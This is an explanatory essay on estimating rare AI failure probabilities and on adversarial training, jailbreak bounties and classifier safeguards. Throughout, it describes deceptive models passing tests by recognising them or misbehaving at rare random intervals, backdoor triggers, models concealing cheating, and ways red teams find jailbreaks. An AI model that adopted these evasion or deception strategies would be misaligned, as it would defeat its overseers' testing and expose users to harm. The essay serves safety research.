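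Even a common failure can stay hidden if people do not read the records. Before Kouremetis's audit, one review had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known hacking test, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The gap between these figures and Kouremetis's 37.1% shows how much an estimate can depend on where reviewers look. The reviews covered different models and counted different things, so the gap is not evidence that cheating increased. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for reading the records, since AISI found that they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

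If people notice and report only a share v of ordinary failures, attackers have a/(npv) attempts before the first public report from ordinary use. With one report for every thousand failures, attackers would have 8 million attempts, rather than 8,000, to find a one-in-a-billion failure in the popular chatbot. They would then usually be the first to publish a failure that users had already met hundreds of times.

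Reporting can also be biased the other way, toward accidental failures. Criminals have good reason to keep a working attack secret, and a screenshot of a chatbot telling a student to die will be shared more widely than one of 157,308 successful jailbreaks.

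## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

Even a complete public record would cover only failures that have already happened. Some failures would be so harmful that developers want to estimate their probability before anyone has seen an example. ARC thinks these estimates could also expose a deceptive model that passes every test.

### Why a deceptive model should fail more often

Even a deceptively aligned model that is extremely good at telling tests from real opportunities will probably make an occasional mistake. ARC argues that these mistakes give it a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour than an honest model, although both probabilities may be tiny.

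Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a billion tests, while an honest model takes a catastrophic action by accident once in 10²⁰. If a red team ran a million tests on each model, it would almost certainly see nothing wrong with either. But if it estimated the two probabilities, it could tell the models apart even if one estimate were a thousand times too low and the other a thousand times too high.

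A deceptive model might not need to recognise tests to pass them. ARC points out that a model typically spends more time in use than in training, so it could misbehave at random with a low, constant probability. If that probability were one in ten million per message, the model would have a 90% chance of passing a million tests without misbehaving, and would then misbehave about 250 times in a day of 2.5 billion messages.

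The argument does not cover a model that waits for evidence testers cannot fake, because its failure rate in tests may be exactly zero.

### Four methods and a known answer

Researchers can check an estimate of a very rare event's probability only if they know the true value, so Wu and Hilton chose an event simple enough to simulate billions of times. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The models always output the token with the highest score, and the "failure" was outputting one particular target token.

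The team ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Even the most common target would turn up less than once on average in that many runs, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. (The true values are themselves rough for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.)

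Two of the methods use importance sampling, with the altered distribution applied to a model's inputs instead of its answers. The other two extrapolate from ordinary samples:

- Token-gradient importance sampling treats each position in the input separately. It estimates how much each possible token there raises the target's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling takes a random walk through possible inputs. It replaces one token at a time and favours inputs that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreaks.
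- Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each set of activations into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent.
- Gaussian logit difference measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

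Pairing the parts turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model chooses the target only when both parts have some unusual property, and each property independently occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The true probability is then one in 100 million, so the 65,536 samples will almost certainly include no input with both properties. But each property will appear in about 6.6 of them, which gives about 43 successes among the 4.3 billion pairs. That rate matches the true probability of one in 100 million.

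The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
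| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but its estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to every estimate being about 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low. The random walk overtook the token-gradient method on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that stronger existing sampling methods might have done better, but the team did not try them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

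### Why importance sampling still needs a failure

Importance sampling adds up the weights of the failing inputs it finds, so if it finds none, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton conclude that the method is at least as hard as the search a red team carries out before adversarial training.

Importance sampling can fail on a model that outputs a 256-bit hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular hash, so the method would estimate its probability as zero. But anyone who knows what the model does can treat the hash as random and put the probability of that hash at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

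Quadratic logit decomposition does not need a failing input, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. With far more samples, it improved and then levelled off because that assumption was false, and it still performed worse than importance sampling.

The ranking in the table also depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before calculating the losses, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. When they compared unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those targets.

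The best method then depends on which errors matter more. Quadratic logit decomposition did better on a score that heavily penalised underestimates, because it usually erred by overestimating. When the score weighted the two kinds of error more evenly, Parulekar and Liu's own method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. For a failure that could be catastrophic, a developer may sensibly prefer the method that overestimates.

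### Turning one small probability into several larger ones

Parulekar and Liu's method is one of several that approach a rare event in stages. Eshra and colleagues use another, subset simulation, to estimate how often a model produces extremely long outputs. Few random prompts lead to 20,000 tokens of output, but more lead to 1,000, and some of those prompts are close to ones that lead to 2,000.

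For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the calculation went as follows:

1. The team ran the model on 1,000 random prompts. The 100 longest outputs had at least 878 tokens, so the probability of reaching 878 was about 0.1.
2. They made small random changes to those 100 prompts, rejecting any change that took the output below 878 tokens. After 900 more runs they again had 1,000 samples, all at 878 or above. The longest tenth reached 1,719.
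3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth reached 8,118.
4. They repeated it from 8,118 tokens. This time 335 of the 1,000 samples reached the target of 20,000.

The estimate is the product of the four probabilities:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. The whole calculation took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained only about one output of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

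The advantage over ordinary sampling grows as the event gets rarer, because each further factor of ten requires only 900 more runs. In principle, nine stages and 8,200 runs would be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. But errors accumulate from stage to stage, and changing the prompts too little can leave them all clustered around one kind of failure. Eshra and colleagues compared their results with ordinary sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at probabilities too low for such a check.

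The team generated its 40-token prompts from random numbers, using a language model's numerical representation of words, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in deployment. The prompts were odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first ones sent to Sonnet. Nemotron Nano 9B, a model from Nvidia, reached 20,000 tokens on 55% of prompts when the team generated them with Nemotron's own representation, but on 0.9% when it used a smaller model's.

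The method still revealed that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached the 20,000-token limit on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used all the tokens and the model returned no visible text.

Subset simulation also needs a measure that increases as inputs get closer to causing a failure. Output length works well because an output of 8,000 tokens is partway to 20,000. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password has no such measure. The method approaches failures gradually, but it still has to find some, because its last stage counts actual cases.

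Parulekar and Liu avoid this requirement by working with activations instead of prompts. They fit a probability distribution to a model's ordinary activations, then move in stages towards activations that would make it choose the target token, even if no real input produces them. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits, and with random hexadecimal text a poor fit led to some severe underestimates.

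### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to the randomness in a model's answers. The researchers pause a batch of answers at intervals while the model is writing them, make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. Each group of similar answers keeps its total probability, which the copies share equally, so the estimate is right on average however badly the researchers judge which answers are promising. They base these judgements on the model's activations, and better judgements make the estimate less noisy.

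Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use importance sampling with an altered copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did. They train the copy to produce the event more often, using a smooth score that can improve before the event first occurs, so they need no examples of the event to start. Their method estimated much smaller probabilities than Angell and colleagues could check. In one group of tests, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to train the copy.

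The team compared its results with independent estimates of the true probabilities. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish the deceptive model from the honest one in the invented example, where the failure rates differ by a factor of 100 billion. But the largest model in these experiments had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The method also needs a score that guides it towards the event, which may be hard to write for a failure nobody has imagined.

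### Calculating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would like to calculate failure probabilities from a model's structure, without searching for failures. Its *ARC progress update* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with around a million runs and multiply the results.

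The structure of a real network is far more complicated, and ARC does not expect people to understand it fully. ARC wants an algorithm that calculates an estimate from an explanation of the network, perhaps one as long as the network itself. It calls such an estimate mechanistic. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that would let such an algorithm do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time.

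ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for the simplest case, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The task was to estimate a network's average output when its inputs are random draws from a bell curve.

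Sampling would run many inputs through the network and average the outputs. The new method runs none. It passes a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer, in the form of quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The calculation has four steps:

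1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no higher-order cumulants.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with a simple algebraic rule.
3. At each fixed function, approximate the new cumulants by replacing the function with a sum of polynomials.
4. At the output, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

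If the calculation keeps cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width (the number of units in each layer). For a given small error, the best version takes time proportional to n, compared with n² for sampling. Wu and colleagues proved these results for networks of fixed depth whose fixed functions are polynomials.

In experiments at width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed calculation did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody had seriously tried to speed up.

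The team also tested the method on rare events. They changed the last fixed function to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average a probability. The calculation used about as many operations as N = 5,695 ordinary samples. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30%.

With 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling would have a typical error of about 1,000% at that probability, far worse than always guessing zero. It would need around 6 million samples to reduce the error to 30%. The new method continued to outperform every alternative tested until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

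### From random networks to trained ones

The method does not yet work well on trained networks, which are the ones people use. In a wide network with random weights, the distribution of activations stays close to a bell curve, so the lowest-order departures from that curve matter most. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the algorithm has no way to determine which ones to track.

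ARC's earlier work on tail risk describes a related problem with any method that summarises one layer at a time. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the answer and the input. The next layer calculates the same function again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. But if the function is too complicated for the summary to capture, the summary doesn't preserve how the first answer depends on the input. The method then treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match at 50%.

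As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which parts of the structure matter and updating the advice after every training step. If producing the advice took as much computation as training the network, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. By late 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's executive director, calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet".

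If the method worked on trained networks, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe that had never appeared in its training examples. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

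### Choosing the inputs and recognising a catastrophe

Even with better algorithms, researchers would still have to choose which inputs to consider. To expose a deceptive model, the input distribution has to give some probability to inputs on which the model would misbehave. Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use, however improbable. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or using the whole range of inputs that a red team's methods could generate.

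A distribution over every possible string would include all the failing inputs, but almost all of the strings would be nonsense, so the failure rate might have little to do with realistic use. ARC also concedes that these approaches would miss some deceptive models, such as one that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that testers cannot solve. ARC hopes to build all the information the model has about its future inputs into the estimate, but does not yet know how.

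The estimate also depends on the catastrophe detector. ARC would start building one from a weaker AI system that developers trust. The weaker system would have more time than the stronger model, and could question the stronger model about each part of a proposed action or run experiments to check its answers.

A detector like this could miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it recognised only 1% of them, the deceptive model in the earlier example would have an estimated failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ instead of 10⁻⁹, still far above the honest model's 10⁻²⁰. But if the detector could never recognise certain catastrophes, and the deceptive model could identify them, the model could cause only those and its estimated failure rate would be zero.

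False alarms could also hide the difference, because a detector might mistake some harmless actions for catastrophes. If one input in 10 million led each model to propose such an action, both would have an estimated failure rate of about 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton therefore recommend defining a catastrophe so strictly that no model could trigger the detector by accident.

### The satisfiability objection

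There is also a general reason to doubt that any algorithm can estimate these probabilities accurately. ARC illustrates it with 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause gives values for up to three variables and holds if at least one of them has its given value. For example, a clause might hold if x₁ is true, x₃ is false or x₄ is true. The formula holds only if every clause does.

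Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever the values in its input satisfy a particular formula. Its failure rate on random inputs is the share of all possible inputs that satisfy the formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can reliably tell whether a formula has a solution or approximate how many it has. An algorithm that accurately estimated the failure rate of every model could do both, so it probably could not be fast.

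ARC replies that a reasonable estimate may be enough. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so it holds with probability 7/8. Treating C such clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ. In ARC's example, with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67%, while the true share is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. The estimate can be far off for a particular formula, but it is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas.

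An estimate can be reasonable even if it is never exactly right. Suppose half of the formulas of some kind have no solution, the other half have exactly one among N possible inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell them apart. For each formula, the true failure rate is either 0 or 1/N, so with no further information, the sensible estimate is 1/(2N).

Training selects a model, so an estimate that treats the model as random could be badly wrong. For example, if training had favoured formulas with many solutions, (7/8)ᶜ would be far too low. But ARC argues that because training made that selection, the information needed to correct the estimate was available at some point in training. ARC hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and revise it at every training step, using the same information that shaped the model. The estimate might never be exact, but it could reflect that the model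 had acquired a way of deliberately causing harm.

This is a reason to keep looking for a method, which ARC does not yet have. The reply is also less helpful to someone who receives a finished model from another company. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks, and for networks an adversary has designed, will require a record of how the weights came about, and a company that had planted a backdoor would have good reason to withhold that record.

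## Training against failures that have been found

Nobody can yet calculate how often a large trained model will fail in ways that no one has seen, but developers can train a model on the failures that someone has found. Adversarial training does this in a loop:

1. Developers train a model on ordinary examples.
2. An adversary, which may be a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly.
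3. The developers label each failing input with the behaviour they want.
4. They add these examples to the training data and retrain the model.
5. The adversary attacks the retrained model, and the loop repeats until the searches stop finding failures or the money runs out.

When searches stop finding failures, developers hope that none remain. In 2018 Christiano explained why some probably do, using a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. Each failure then takes slightly longer to find than all the earlier ones combined. A year of searching finds 23 failures, and a thousand years finds only 33. If a year of worldwide use amounted to a million years of searching, it would reveal 43, including 20 that a developer would have missed in a year of searching.

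The problem arises whenever each failure is much harder to find than the last, and the exact doubling is only an illustration. Christiano expected the world to produce many types of failure that developers' searches would miss, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

### Fewer failures or better-hidden ones

Retraining can shrink a model's failure set, or it can leave the set unchanged but make those failures harder to find. Suppose the engineering assistant with the 20-field form fails on a million forms, and retraining fixes all but one, so the failure rate falls by a factor of a million. If the suggestions still grow more alarming as a form gets closer to the last bad one, the patient searcher can still find it by trying at most 181 forms.

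If another round of retraining removed the warning signs and left that last failure in place, ordinary clients would be no safer, but attackers would lose their only practical method.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that if a misaligned AI is trying to get through training undetected, blocking some of its strategies achieves little because it can use another. But the training process itself is not aimed at producing a harmful model, so making such models rarer among its possible results does reduce the danger.

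### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried the loop on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a character got injured in the new sentence, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above about 0.2%. The team treated any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

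Such a strict limit rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage, because the first model could write replacements, and raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Paid contractors attacked the classifier by writing descriptions of injuries that it gave a low score. They worked by hand in the first round, and in the second GPT-3 reworded their successful examples. In the third, the team gave them a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training examples.

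| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After the training, the contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. The team measured no improvement on ordinary stories, but with so few misses, it could easily have failed to detect a modest one. If the expected number of misses had fallen from two to one, the chance of still seeing two or more would be 26%. The team would have been much more likely to detect a tenfold fall.

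In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published four months after the paper, Redwood Research said it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated flagrant failures. A researcher using the rewriting tool needed about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, but which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

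Redwood blamed several of its own choices. It had told the contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on the worst kind. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the third round of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. It also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' examples, which would not help with other failures. Because better choices might have worked, Redwood did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training must fail.

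Redwood also decided that it had studied the wrong kind of failure. A classifier can miss an injury because it does not understand the sentence, which is a benign failure. Redwood wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that only a competent model could cause, since a model capable of causing them should also be able to learn not to.

### Attacking with a description

A model can fail on inputs that no adversary can write. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) uses Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody had factored it when the essay appeared, so testers could not produce the factors, just as they could not produce a hash collision.

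Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier. In this version, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates two probabilities, and training penalises the model according to their product:

(chance that a real input fits the description) × (chance that the model misbehaves on an input that fits).

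If one in a million inputs is of this kind and the model fails on 50% of them, they add one in 2 million to its failure rate.

Christiano set two conditions for such a scheme. Behaving well on every permitted description must still be easy enough for a model, and the adversary must be able to find a description that exposes any failure the model has. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass. Hubinger would allow more general descriptions and rely on the first probability to give little weight to those that real inputs are unlikely to fit.

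Estimating the second probability is the hard part. The overseer cannot run the model on factors that nobody knows, so it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. This requires interpretability tools that a deceptive model cannot fool. In Hubinger's scheme the overseer is an enhanced version of the model, so the developers must also stop a misaligned model from corrupting its own oversight.

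### Changing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training makes the adversary's task easier in another way, by letting it alter the model's internal activations. If some number inside a network records whether a secret password has appeared, an adversary that can change that number can trigger the failure without knowing the password.

A network can be split into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training finds a small change δ to the input that makes the output g(f(x + δ)) as bad as possible, then trains the network to give a good output anyway. Latent adversarial training does the same with a small change δ to the activations, so the output is g(f(x) + δ).

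If the limit on the size of δ is too tight, the adversary cannot reproduce some failures that real inputs would cause, but if it is too loose, the adversary can make any network fail, for instance by writing a harmful answer straight into the last layer.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared latent and ordinary adversarial training in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted triggers in models, then applied each method without using examples that contained the triggers. They also tested an image classifier against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had used in training. In that test, the latent method improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack by 68% more than the ordinary method did.

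The results for text were less impressive. On Redwood's injury data, the latent method's advantage was only about 1%. In two experiments on removing planted triggers from a chatbot, each method did better in one, and with some settings either method could entrench the triggers. The latent method was also less predictable, because its results depended on which layer the adversary altered and by how much, and the team knew of no principled way to choose the amount.

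In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary the more specific goal of finding activations that made a model comply with a harmful request. They tested Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The average success rate was 19.6% against the original model, 6.0% after ordinary training to refuse, and 1.8% when the team added adversaries that altered the model's activations and its representations of words. Refusal training alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

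The side effects were small. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On an older Llama model, the method took less than a 700th of the computation of another method that searched for actual failing text, and did as well or better on nearly every measure. The team still found jailbreaks for the newer model by hand. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) has since described a more efficient version for classifiers built from language models, but leaves tests on open-ended writing to later work.

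### Robustness amplification

All these methods need an adversary that can find something, even if only a description or a pattern of activations. Robustness amplification, which Christiano described to Wei Dai in 2016, would instead build a robust system from a less robust one, so that the new system behaves well on every input distribution that is easy enough to sample from.

This idea was modeled on reliability amplification, which deals with random errors. Suppose a system gets any given question wrong 10% of the time, and three copies vote on the answer. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Treating each trio as a single system and repeating the vote twice more takes 27 copies and cuts the error rate to about one in 63,000.

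Voting cannot help with an input on which every copy fails. Christiano hoped another procedure could shrink the set of such inputs a little in each round, making it exponentially small after many rounds, as long as most inputs were fine to begin with. For instance, the copies might divide a question into pieces so that no copy received the whole of a carefully built input. Christiano thought the set's size should be measured by how hard it is to find an input in it.

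At best, this would remove the vulnerabilities that come from the overseer, whose judgement the trained system learns to follow. Suppose a human overseer would approve something dangerous after hearing a misleading argument. A model that imitates the overseer will inherit this weakness, while an amplified overseer might resist the argument. But developers would still have to train a network to imitate the amplified overseer, and the network could make new mistakes. Christiano said the process could not fix these flaws from learning. There may also be a limit to how robust a given type of model can become, however good its overseer is.

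### Safeguards around deployed models

AI companies have also added defences outside the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and block those that appear to concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to try to get past a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The highest-scoring attacks mostly exploited the grading scheme without really defeating the classifiers.

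The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the human attackers never targeted that version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human attacks on four later systems. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight dangerous questions.

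| System | High-risk attacks found | Real requests refused | Extra computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Each answer checked together with its request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first, costlier one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

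The final version clearly uses much less computation. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker, because attackers found so few high-risk attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, with a 12% chance of one or none. The questions, the prizes and the models being guarded also changed between some of the tests.

No one in the prize programme found an attack on the third system that produced answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A successful attack can make a model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of a kind that could evade the first system, and to 49% under another.

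Tests by outsiders show a similar rise in the effort needed to find an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

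The protection also varies between kinds of harm and between models. The institute's Xander Davies reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into defence.

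In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR AI reports that its automated toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the tests, it estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

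Companies can also patch a jailbreak after it appears. *Rapid Response* (2024) retrained a guard model on a few examples of each new jailbreak and on automatically generated variations of them. Similar attacks and some unfamiliar ones then succeeded substantially less often, and refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly.

Patching works best when jailbreaks are already slow to find. Suppose a company patches each jailbreak 24 hours after its first use, and the attacker then starts looking for another. The attacker will have a working jailbreak 77% of the time if each search takes seven hours, and 44% of the time if each takes 30 hours. A company cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and those people can also switch off any separate classifiers.

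### Search time and ordinary use

If attackers need more time to find a failure, that is good evidence that the system has become safer against them. It is much weaker evidence that the system has become safer in ordinary use, because search time also depends on who is searching and what tools they have. Redwood's rewriting tool cut the time needed to find a failure in the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13, but it did not change the classifier, which was no more likely than before to miss an injury in an ordinary story.

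Search time can still put an upper limit on the ordinary failure rate. If a red team needs 20,000 attempts on average to find a failure, and does at least as well as it would by trying ordinary inputs at random, the failure rate is at most one in 20,000. For a chatbot that receives 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be up to 125,000 failures daily. If retraining doubles the search to 40,000 attempts, the limit halves, but the actual rate could have been one in a billion both before and after retraining.

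Even this limit does not hold if the red team does worse than chance. Retraining may teach a model to recognise the style of the red team's attacks, as Redwood suspected of its classifier, while leaving it just as likely to fail on an ordinary user's request. The red team would then take longer and longer to find a failure, while the failure rate in ordinary use stayed the same.
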